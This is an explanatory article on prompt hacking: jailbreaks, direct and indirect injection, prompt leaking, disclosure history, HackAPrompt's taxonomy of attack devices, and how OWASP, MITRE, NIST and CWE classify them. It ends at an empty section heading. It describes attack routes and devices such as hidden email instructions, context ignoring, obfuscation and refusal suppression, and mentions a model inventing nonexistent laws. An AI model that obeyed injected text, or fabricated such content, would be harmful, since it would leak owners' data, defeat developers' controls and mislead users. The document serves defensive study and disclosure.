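# Prompt hacking as a security discipline: how manipulations of language models are found, reported, graded and fixed

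## What prompt hacking is

Prompt hacking means manipulating a language model through its input so that it does something its developer or user did not want. The term covers jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking. Some people do it for amusement and some to steal or defraud. Others do it as authorised security work for companies that employ or pay them to attack a model before someone hostile does, and to report what they find.

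A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Because ordinary language steers the model, an attacker needs little equipment. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) contrasted this with earlier attacks on machine learning, which typically relied on powerful optimisation techniques. Attacking through prompts takes less skill and money, and almost no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

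### What a deployed model receives

Suppose the owner of an email assistant asks it to summarise the morning's messages. The model receives more than that request. The application starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions: summarise briefly, keep a polite tone, do not reveal these rules. It then adds the owner's request, the messages it has fetched from the inbox, and perhaps some older documents found by a search. If the assistant has checked a calendar, the application also adds the result of that check (a tool result). It joins these pieces end to end, and the model processes them as one sequence of tokens.

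The developer wrote the system prompt and the owner wrote the request, but anyone with the owner's address can write a message. Developers therefore wrap each piece of text in a role tag that marks it as system text, user text or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags as marks of privilege, meaning that the system prompt takes priority over user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions.

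*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formally defines the intended order. It ranks sources of text in five levels, starting with the most privileged, L0: the platform's own rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. If instructions at two levels conflict, the model must follow the higher one; if they are compatible, it follows both. The model has to get the priority right for all ten pairs of levels. The emails in the example are at the lowest level, so nothing in them should override the owner's instructions.

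Nothing in an ordinary language model enforces this ranking. An operating system can deny a program access to another program's memory, whatever the program contains. The model's tags are just more tokens in the same sequence, and it follows them only to the extent that it has been trained to. The training OpenAI described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the ranking. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on model architecture, reports that current designs have no built-in mechanism for telling instructions from data. It cites experiments by Zverev and colleagues in which none of the tested models separated the two reliably, and neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem.

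The simplest remedy would be to state the order of priority in the prompt. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark that measures whether models follow this order, tested this and found no noticeable improvement. With or without the added text, GPT-4o scored above 90 on the safety tasks, and the averages for Llama 3.1 70B stayed under 20.

Ye and colleagues propose an explanation for why the tags fail. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only what a tag changes inside the model. On real conversations, the probes sorted text by its style, classifying a passage that resembled a user's request as user text even when the tag marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where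 it was strongest. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the measurements come from models with open weights, and closed commercial models may differ in degree.

### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking

The kinds of prompt hacking are easiest to tell apart by asking who attacks whom, and through what.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and the target is the model developer's safeguards. The owner of the email assistant might want a threatening letter to a colleague, which the model would normally refuse to write, and might word the request to avoid a refusal. The attack is in the user's own text, and any harm falls on people outside the conversation, here the colleague. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

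Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a visitor might get a company's email assistant to write poems at the company's expense, which harms the developer.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model processes while working, without interacting with the model directly. For example, he might send an assistant's owner an email that contains, besides its normal content, a sentence telling the assistant to leave the complaint in the next message out of its summary. The owner asks for a summary as usual and may never notice that the complaint is missing. Greshake and colleagues, who introduced the concept, classified the ways of delivering such text. It can be placed on a web page that a search later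 retrieves, or sent by email. A user can unknowingly paste it in along with something copied from a website. It can also be in an image, or in text that a person looking at the page cannot see.

Prompt leaking means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. The attacker is usually a user, and the victim is the developer, whose system prompt may contain internal rules or represent a lot of paid work. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) predicted start-ups whose main asset would be a carefully written prompt, and showed that a direct injection could extract one.

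Sources disagree about how prompt injection and jailbreaking are related. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text. In a March 2024 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), he argued that jailbreaking is a separate and mostly milder problem that usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, though models could do far less then than they can now. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, from Learn Prompting, the teaching site behind the HackAPrompt competition, treats the two as distinct but notes that both can generally produce the same harms.

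Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice, as Willison grants. Training builds some safeguards into the model, while others exist only in the system prompt. If the ban on threatening letters is in the system prompt, a user who overrides it has performed both an injection and a jailbreak. Willison also complains, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean any trick typed into a chatbot. A developer who understands the term that way may conclude that the problem concerns rude chatbots and leave the inbox unprotected.

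### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website that looks up a customer may build its SQL command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a half-finished line of code, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The email assistant likewise pastes trusted text and a stranger's text into one string.

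Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer supplies the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database treats the input as a value no matter what it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Within days of his first post, Willison (2022) had already written in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

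In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. David C, one of its technical directors, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for security professionals who know web applications well and assume that the two flaws are alike. He explains that a database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. The fix for SQL injection works because it enforces this existing difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

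A parameterised query permanently fixes an SQL injection flaw. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking which text is data, only makes a prompt injection less likely to work, so an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Blocking known phrases is weaker still because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Willison argues that in security, a defence that works 99% of the time fails, because somebody will look for the remaining 1%.

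Whether the problem is permanent is less certain. David C writes in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and in another, more strongly, that the risk cannot be mitigated. *ASIDE* describes an attempt to separate instructions from data inside the model. It rotates the embeddings of data, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so that a word in an email is represented differently from the same word in an instruction. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its initial training. The rotation is a more dependable signal than a tag, but the model still has to learn to act on it, so the method does not offer the guarantee of a parameterised query.

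David C also compares a manipulated language model to a "confused deputy", an older term in computer security for a program that is tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. A stranger cannot open the messages in an inbox, but he can write to the email assistant, which can open them all. Classical confused deputies can be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do. He also warns that language models could repeat the history of SQL injection, because companies are now building them into most applications. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few of them had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

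### What agents and safety classifiers change

If the assistant only writes summaries, the worst an injected email can do is cause a false summary, which can still do harm if the owner acts on it. The risk grows when the developer connects the model to tools that let it send or delete mail, browse the web or run code. A model that can act in this way is an agent, and the sentence hidden in the email could now make it forward a confidential message to the attacker, for example. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that if an assistant both reads and sends mail, an injection could even spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

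Willison calls the combination that endangers private data a "lethal trifecta": access to that data, contact with untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. An email agent has all three from the start because its job requires them. But researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the conditions, according to a June 2026 conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security vendor Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, also reports Fogel's observation that lists of pre-approved commands, a standard precaution, sometimes made an attack easier because the commands the hijacked agent needed were on the list.

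Attackers are already trying this outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. That month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

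Safety classifiers make jailbreaking harder. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A user who wants a threatening letter must get the main model to write it, then get the letter past a second model whose only task is to detect harmful content.

Injection is harder for a classifier to catch. "Forward the latest sales figures to this address" is an ordinary request when it comes from the owner. It is harmful when it comes from an attacker, and the wording doesn't show who wrote it. Willison therefore warns against buying a filter trained on jailbreaks as protection against injection. Such a filter would block a request for a dangerous recipe but allow the request to forward the sales figures.

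Classifiers also do much better against old attacks than against new ones. Willison discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and 13 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper retested 12 published defences, four of which were filter models. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) against these four ranged from 0% to 26% for a fixed set of known attacks, and from 71% to 94% when automated attackers could adjust their attempts to the defence. Those attackers had many tries. If a filter forces a real attacker to try repeatedly, people watching the logs have a chance to notice.

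### The first reports

Preamble, a small American AI safety company, made the earliest known report of the problem to a developer. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a flaw in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. An older version of Preamble's record adds that the company sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. Neither company told the public about the flaw over the summer.

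On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which a few words of input made GPT-3 abandon a translation task. Simon Willison wrote about them the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection". A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but Willison's post spread it. Within the week, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot belonging to the recruitment firm Remoteli.io and made it repeat or generate whatever they liked (AI Incident Database, *Incident 352*).

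Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September. Its co-founder Jonathan Cefalu explained in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that the issue was all over the news and people had begun to use the attack in earnest. He described himself there as the first to discover it. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also places Cefalu's private report in May, before Goodside's public one in September. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, GPT-3 had no quick fix for the flaw, so it was still there when others found it.

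In September 2022, Cefalu and colleagues released a preprint on how handcrafted inputs mislead language models. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro distinguished injections meant to hijack the model's goal from those meant to leak its prompt. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Until then, they wrote, everyone had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

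### The vocabulary of security reporting

Preamble had to decide for itself whom to notify and how long to wait before going public. Software security has had conventions for these decisions for decades, and AI companies have adopted many of them.

Suppose a researcher finds that an incoming email can make the assistant forward private mail. She first looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, the published rules for reporting flaws. The policy states its scope, which is the products and kinds of flaw it covers. It often includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

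Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. OpenAI's security contact file, for instance, lists a page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, a coordinated disclosure policy and an email address. When a report arrives, staff at the vendor or the platform check it, grade it and send it to the right team, a step known as triage. The outcome can depend heavily on whether they consider the behaviour a flaw at all, which is often disputed for language models.

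In red teaming, a company assigns employees or hires contractors to attack its system as a real adversary would, often before release. They usually have a defined target and sometimes have access that outsiders lack. They are paid even if they find nothing, whereas bounty hunters choose what to look at and earn money only for valid finds.

If the flaw is confirmed, it may receive a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw one identifier, so that vendors, customers and journalists know they are discussing the same flaw. An injection much like the researcher's is listed as CVE-2025-32711. In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs disclosed that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak sensitive information. Microsoft had patched the flaw in May and knew of no affected customers.

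The number identifies a flaw but doesn't show how severe it is. Security teams rate severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a victim must act first, and how much the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A score of 9.0 or higher is critical. The forwarding flaw would score high on several of these factors because the attacker needs no account and can attack from anywhere, though the owner may first have to ask for a summary.

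## How the techniques are classified

Specialists describe a manipulation by naming its technique, because a CVE number only identifies the flaw and a CVSS score only grades it. They can sort a technique by its aim (what the attacker wants), its route (how the text reaches the model), its device (the trick of wording or formatting that makes the model comply), or its breadth (how many models and requests it works on). Published classifications use different criteria from this list, and some mix them.

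### One finding sorted four ways

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in tickets called issues, some of them private. GCVE's vulnerability database page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE-2024-3303, a GitLab flaw made public in February 2025. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue.

The aim is clear, but an attacker could pursue it by different routes and with different devices. He might type the text into an assistant himself or leave it in a comment for somebody else's assistant to read, and the same issue would leak. A plain command might be enough, or he might need to disguise it. As for breadth, the record lists the affected versions of GitLab, from 16.0 up to the patches in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The list shows which installations had the flaw, but not whether the same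 wording would work on another company's assistant.

The same technique can also serve different aims. An attacker who has found a comment field the assistant reads, and a wording it follows, could use both to ask it to change the issue instead of revealing it. Breadth matters most for severity, because a universal jailbreak is a bigger problem than a wording that works on one request.

### The HackAPrompt competition

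The largest early collection of techniques came from HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023 whose 13 sponsors included OpenAI and Preamble. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe how they ran the competition and what they collected.

The organisers wrote ten challenges modelled on real applications, such as a translation bot and a story generator. Each challenge was a template containing a developer's instructions and a gap for the user's text. The competitor filled the gap and chose one of three models to run the whole prompt: GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or FlanT5-XXL, an open model. To solve the challenge, the competitor had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a key hidden in the template. Some templates included worked examples, some filtered out certain words, and one accepted only emojis.

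The competition's organisers list six aims of prompt hacking: leaking the prompt, reconstructing training data, causing harmful actions, producing harmful information, wasting an application's tokens and denying service to other users. The competition tested prompt leaking directly. For harmful actions and harmful information, entrants instead had to make the model print a harmless phrase, so that a program could check the results and nobody had to generate dangerous text. The organisers reasoned that someone who can force an exact phrase may also be able to force an insult or a command to a connected tool. This substitute is weaker for jailbreaking, because printing a harmless phrase breaks the developer's instructions but doesn't test whether an attack can overcome the refusals a model learned in training.

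To score a successful prompt, the organisers subtracted its length in tokens from 10,000 and multiplied the result by the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10. They doubled the score for ChatGPT, which had proved harder to manipulate in their own tests. A 500-token prompt that succeeded against ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. (These figures follow the paper's worked example; its printed formula has 100,000 in place of 10,000.) The organisers penalised length to encourage short injections, because some developers had proposed limiting the length of input as a defence. Teams of up to four competed for prizes worth $37,500. The organisers reran every submission with the model's randomness set as low as possible.

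More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts. They tried out 560,161 of these on the competition's practice page, where 7.7% succeeded, and formally submitted 41,596, of which 83.2% succeeded. The difference is unsurprising, since people experimented on the practice page and submitted what had worked. The rates by model were close together:

| Model | Success rate | Successes | Prompts |
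|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 7% | 4,113 | 55,854 |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 19,930 | 276,506 |
| FlanT5-XXL | 8% | 19,252 | 227,801 |

The paper's caption attributes these figures to the submitted prompts, but they add up exactly to the totals for the practice page. They are also weak evidence of which model was safest, because competitors picked their own targets. Double points drew them to ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize drew them to FlanT5-XXL, so each model faced a different mix of people and challenges. The clearer result is that competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the emoji challenge, which may have no solution.

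### The families of devices

Schulhoff and colleagues began their taxonomy by listing every technique they could find in earlier papers. They merged duplicates, added techniques that competitors had invented, and settled on one definition for each. Two earlier papers, for example, had used "direct instruction attack" and "direct injection attack" for different things, so the team renamed both. They then broke each technique into its parts. The finished taxonomy covers 29 techniques and records two relations between them. One technique can be a type of another, as misspelling is a type of obfuscation, or it can contain another, as a compound instruction contains simple ones.

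In general terms, the main families are these:

- A simple instruction adds one command to the application's prompt.
- A compound instruction combines two or more commands, as almost all the competition's prompts did.
- Context ignoring tells the model to disregard the instructions it already has.
- A special-case attack presents the attacker's command as an exception to the developer's rules.
- Context switching extends the developer's task to include the attacker's, or makes it look finished so that a new one can begin.
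- A few-shot attack supplies a pattern of inputs and outputs for the model to continue.
- A defined-dictionary attack uses such a pattern to neutralise instructions that the developer placed after the user's text.
- Obfuscation changes how words are written, so that a filter misses them and the model still understands.
- Task deflection disguises the forbidden request as some other task.
- Cognitive hacking sets up a role or a fictional scene in which the forbidden behaviour seems to belong.
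- Refusal suppression, prefix injection and style injection constrain the form of the answer so that a refusal becomes less likely.
- Repetition and distractor attacks restate the command or surround it with irrelevant ones.
- Context overflow, which a team discovered during the competition, uses up the space the model has for its reply.
- Recursive prompt hacking makes one model's output carry an instruction to a second model that checks it.

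Even this list mixes devices with other categories. Recursive prompt hacking is a route through two models, and the appendix that covers it also lists direct and indirect injection.

To estimate how common each family was, the team had GPT-4 label 1,000 of the prompts. Its labels matched the team's own about 75% of the time. In the paper's text, the most common family after simple and compound instructions is context ignoring, but in the caption of its chart it is context continuation, a form of context switching. Because of this contradiction and the many uncertain labels, the ranking is a poor guide to where a defender should spend money.

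### Classifications for other jobs

HackAPrompt's taxonomy is useful for comparing prompts, while OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to help developers decide what to protect first. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first, as it did in the 2023 and 2025 editions. OWASP defines it by its effect, as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* adds that this input can come from a legitimate user, so OWASP's definition doesn't require an attacker.

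Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how OWASP ordered its list. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and a record of real incidents, new in this edition, counted for one quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims seldom noticed them. Some injections may also be counted in other categories. If a prompt injected through an email causes a leak, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list.

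MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. Analysts can use it to describe an intrusion step by step. According to the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, version 5.4.0, from February 2026, contains 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques. ATLAS separates writing a prompt from delivering it. Its *LLM Prompt Crafting* entry covers composing a prompt and refining it until it works consistently, while the prompt injection entry covers ways of getting it to the model. Jailbreaking has its own entry but overlaps with prompt injection, because *Direct*, the entry on direct injection, includes misusing a model to generate harmful content.

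NIST's taxonomy is meant as a common vocabulary for people who write standards and guidance. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It also gives each attack a number. Vassilev said in a presentation that the numbers would allow precise references and help companies build products that check compliance. Prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.018, but is listed under four attacker aims: violations of availability, integrity and privacy, and misuse. Cisco, which employs two of Vassilev's co-authors, explains that misuse means producing output that could harm others. Jailbreaking falls under this heading.

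The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, is for programmers looking for the root cause of a flaw. Unlike CVE, which numbers individual flaws, it numbers types of flaw. The relevant entry, *CWE-1427*, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. The entry was added in November 2024 and appears in version 4.19.1. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry's latest change to 30 April 2026.

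MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection and rates cleaning up the user's input as a highly effective remedy. That is hard to reconcile with David C's point that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly. The remedy does work in MITRE's first example, where the application takes two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else. An email assistant can't apply such a rule, because an email can contain any text.

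The five classifications also place the same attacks differently:

| Classification | What it sorts | Jailbreaking | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Devices | Separate from prompt injection | Recognised, but absent from the competition |
| OWASP | Risks to an application | A kind of direct injection | Part of prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' actions | An entry of its own | A sub-technique of prompt injection |
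| NIST | Attacks, by what they violate | No number of its own | A number of its own |
| CWE-1427 | Faults in a product | Possibly another weakness | Possibly another weakness |

People filing reports do not always follow these distinctions. GCVE lists a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools, under CWE-1427. Files in a downloaded project could override an AI agent's system prompt. Those files come from a third party, and MITRE suggests that another entry might fit such cases better. In August 2026, GCVE counted 19 flaws filed under CWE-1427, far too few to measure how common prompt injection is. The count also depends on which entry each reporter chose.

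OWASP publishes mappings between its lists and the others, and OWASP's *Resources Library* has a larger table linking 51 vulnerabilities to established security frameworks. The mapping is incomplete even within MITRE. MITRE's experimental page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related attack techniques, although ATLAS has several that would fit.

### Images, long conversations and memory

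Most of these categories suit a single piece of text that takes effect at once. Newer attacks often don't fit that description.

In 2026, OWASP expanded prompt injection to include instructions carried by images, audio and video. MITRE's *Indirect* category covers "text or multimedia" that a model takes in from databases or websites. HackAPrompt accepted only text, so Schulhoff and colleagues discuss images in an appendix. Vassilev and colleagues use the type of data to sort attacks on predictive systems, which classify or forecast, but have no matching section for generative systems.

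The category "image" is ambiguous because it can refer to a route or a device. A screenshot of ordinary sentences is a route, like an email. When an attacker alters a picture in ways that people overlook but the model responds to, the alteration is the device. A filter that extracts written words from pictures might catch the screenshot, but it would find no words in the altered picture. If the user himself uploads either kind of picture to get past the model's safeguards, the attack is a jailbreak.

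Manipulations spread over many turns are harder to classify. HackAPrompt judged one prompt at a time, and its taxonomy has a single multi-turn technique, virtualisation, in which the attacker gradually moves the model into a favourable context. Schulhoff and colleagues group it with role-playing attacks under cognitive hacking, although an attacker can escalate gradually without any role or story. MITRE notes in ATLAS that the effects of an injection can last throughout a session, but there one message influences many later answers. In a gradual manipulation, a bad answer results from many messages that may each look harmless alone. Labelling the messages separately would miss the manipulation, so testers have to classify the whole conversation.

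When an assistant has memory, an injected instruction can take effect long after it arrives. Suppose the email assistant from earlier keeps notes between sessions, and an injected message adds an instruction to them. The instruction has no effect until a week later, when the owner asks about a related subject. MITRE's *Triggered* category fits this case best, because it covers malicious text that may already be in the victim's environment and takes effect when a user acts or some event occurs.

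The same finding about a model's memory can fit several OWASP entries. The 2026 entry on prompt injection includes instructions that persist in memory and, as Invicti points out, affect every later session that reads them. The entry on data and model poisoning covers corrupted data that a system retrieves or reuses. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers the search methods that many agents use to look things up in memory. OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that use tools and carry memory between sessions.

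Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents, distinguishes attacks on the search method from prompt injections. An attack on the search method can succeed even if the retrieved text contains no instructions, for instance by exposing one customer's documents to another. If an attack works because the model obeys the stored text, it is a prompt injection. The division between the two Top 10 lists is less clear, and OWASP advises reading both.

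### How a list of devices ages

Individual prompts in a collection quickly become outdated. Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful prompts from the competition on its three models and on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Many worked on models they had not been written for, though not consistently. Prompts that had worked on ChatGPT did poorly when rerun on it, because OpenAI had since updated the model. Prompts written for GPT-3 transferred to GPT-4 better than those written for ChatGPT, perhaps because OpenAI had concentrated on blocking attacks already known from ChatGPT. At least 6,000 prompts worked only some of the time.

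Families of techniques last longer, but some depend on a temporary feature of the models. Context overflow worked because ChatGPT in 2023 had a tight limit on the combined length of prompt and reply. A larger limit makes the trick more expensive or useless. Obfuscation depends on a filter being less able to interpret text than the model it protects. Developers who put a small, cheap filter in front of a large model recreate this gap with each new generation, so obfuscation is likely to remain relevant.

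Lists of techniques also grow over time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions to its taxonomy of prompt injection in July 2026. One undated copy of its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 named techniques, and another lists more than 220. HackAPrompt documented 29. A cataloguer can split one family into any number of named variants, and a vendor has a commercial reason to advertise a long list, so these counts don't show that attackers had seven times as many ideas.

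A list of techniques still helps testers check their coverage. A team that has tried only role-play can see from the list that it hasn't tried obfuscation. MITRE recommends starting with known techniques, adapting them to the system under test, and repeating the tests whenever the model changes. The adaptation is essential, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they retested published filters. Passing every test on a list shows only that a system resists the specific versions tested.

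A list of techniques is less useful for building a detector. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest that word frequencies could help identify attacks. For example, "please" was much rarer in successful prompts than in unsuccessful ones. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could use the same statistics to avoid detection.

Routes and aims change more slowly than devices. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages whatever wording attackers are using, and its owner will always want private mail kept private. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. For example, a developer can block one way of stealing messages, without needing a list of devices, by preventing the assistant from sending mail to unknown addresses.

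## When a manipulation counts as a vulnerability

A vendor may reject a report even if the researcher has classified her technique correctly, because triage staff first decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. This is usually easy with conventional software. For example, a login page that accepts the wrong password is broken. An email assistant is harder to judge because it is supposed to respond helpfully to whatever it reads, so people can reasonably disagree about when it has malfunctioned.

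*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two views of the question. On the outcome view, AI vulnerabilities are ordinary vulnerabilities, while on the separate-rules view they differ enough from other software flaws to need their own policies.

### The two views

The outcome view defines a vulnerability as any weakness that lets someone violate one of the properties security is meant to protect: confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness that lets an attacker extract customer data is therefore a vulnerability whether the attacker uses SQL injection against a database or prompt injection against a model. Under this view, a vendor that already promises to fix data leaks needs no new policy for models.

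Critics can object that this definition misses some of the harm people fear most. If a user jailbreaks a model and obtains instructions for a weapon, no private data has leaked, nobody's account has changed and the service is still running. Piao and colleagues suggest the reply that people expect AI to prevent more harm than they expect other software to prevent. Nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The comparison works for insults, which the user could have written himself, but less well for weapon instructions, because a spell-checker doesn't give its user knowledge he lacks. A defender of the outcome view could instead count the developer's safeguards as part of the system's integrity, so that every jailbreak violates it. But then almost any unwanted answer would count as a vulnerability, and the definition would no longer help sort reports.

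On the separate-rules view, vendors should write rules specifically for AI because a model follows probabilistic rules learned from data, rather than the explicit instructions of conventional software. Attackers can exploit those learned rules, and the model's ability to generate new content, in ways that ordinary threat models (descriptions of who might attack a system and how) leave out. Staff then have trouble classifying a report and reproducing and fixing the flaw.

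*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a May 2026 opinion piece on tianpan.co, attributes the difficulty to the specification. An access check either holds or fails, but a researcher who makes a chatbot respond unhelpfully may only have found something the model has always done. Repair is also a problem, because fixing a model may require retraining it rather than patching a line of code. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quoted it in 2025, excluded model security issues because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

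One objection to separate rules for AI flaws is that conventional software can't be made perfectly secure either. The security engineer Ross Anderson, quoted by Piao and colleagues, summed up the software industry's strategy as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Defenders of separate rules can answer that a programmer can at least close a particular hole for good, while David C of the NCSC denies that this is possible for prompt injection. Another objection is that vendors already handle AI flaws under their old policies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI. But a researcher reading that policy could not have known that Cursor would accept her report.

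A vendor can combine much of the two views by deciding what to fix based on outcome, while still writing special procedures for a manipulation that works one time in ten. The harder disagreement is over whether a harmful answer is a security matter when only the user who asked for it sees it.

### Flaws and vulnerabilities at DEF CON

If "respond helpfully" is too vague to violate, a developer can publish a more exact specification. The organisers of a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried this in August 2024 by judging entries against a model card, which describes what a model should do well and where it falls short. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission.

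The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model enforcing its safeguards. The card stated many of OLMo's properties as rates. For example, it stated that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer does not disprove such a claim, so entrants had to show that the model misbehaved more often than the card indicated.

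The winner began with a jailbreak that produced a forbidden answer about a biological attack, and earned a bounty after adding some statistics. On the second day the organisers introduced a higher tier, which required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples. The winner asked an organiser how a "flaw" differed from a "vulnerability", and understood the answer to mean that entrants should attack the model card instead of the model. In this narrow sense, a vulnerability is a way for an attacker to get past the safeguards, while a flaw is a mismatch between the model's behaviour and its documentation, which can harm users even if nobody attacks.

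The winning entry contained 20 prompts asking for help with laws and legal documents that did not exist, and OLMo often made up their contents. The model card was updated to warn that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was not a replacement for a qualified professional.

On the outcome view this was hardly a vulnerability, since nobody stole or altered anything. But a lawyer could still be harmed by relying on an invented law, and the card gave the organisers a way to recognise the problem. The card had not mentioned legal advice, so the winner exposed an omission rather than a false figure. A developer who promises very little in a card leaves researchers with little to disprove. An email agent could also match its card exactly and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

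### The policies of 264 vendors

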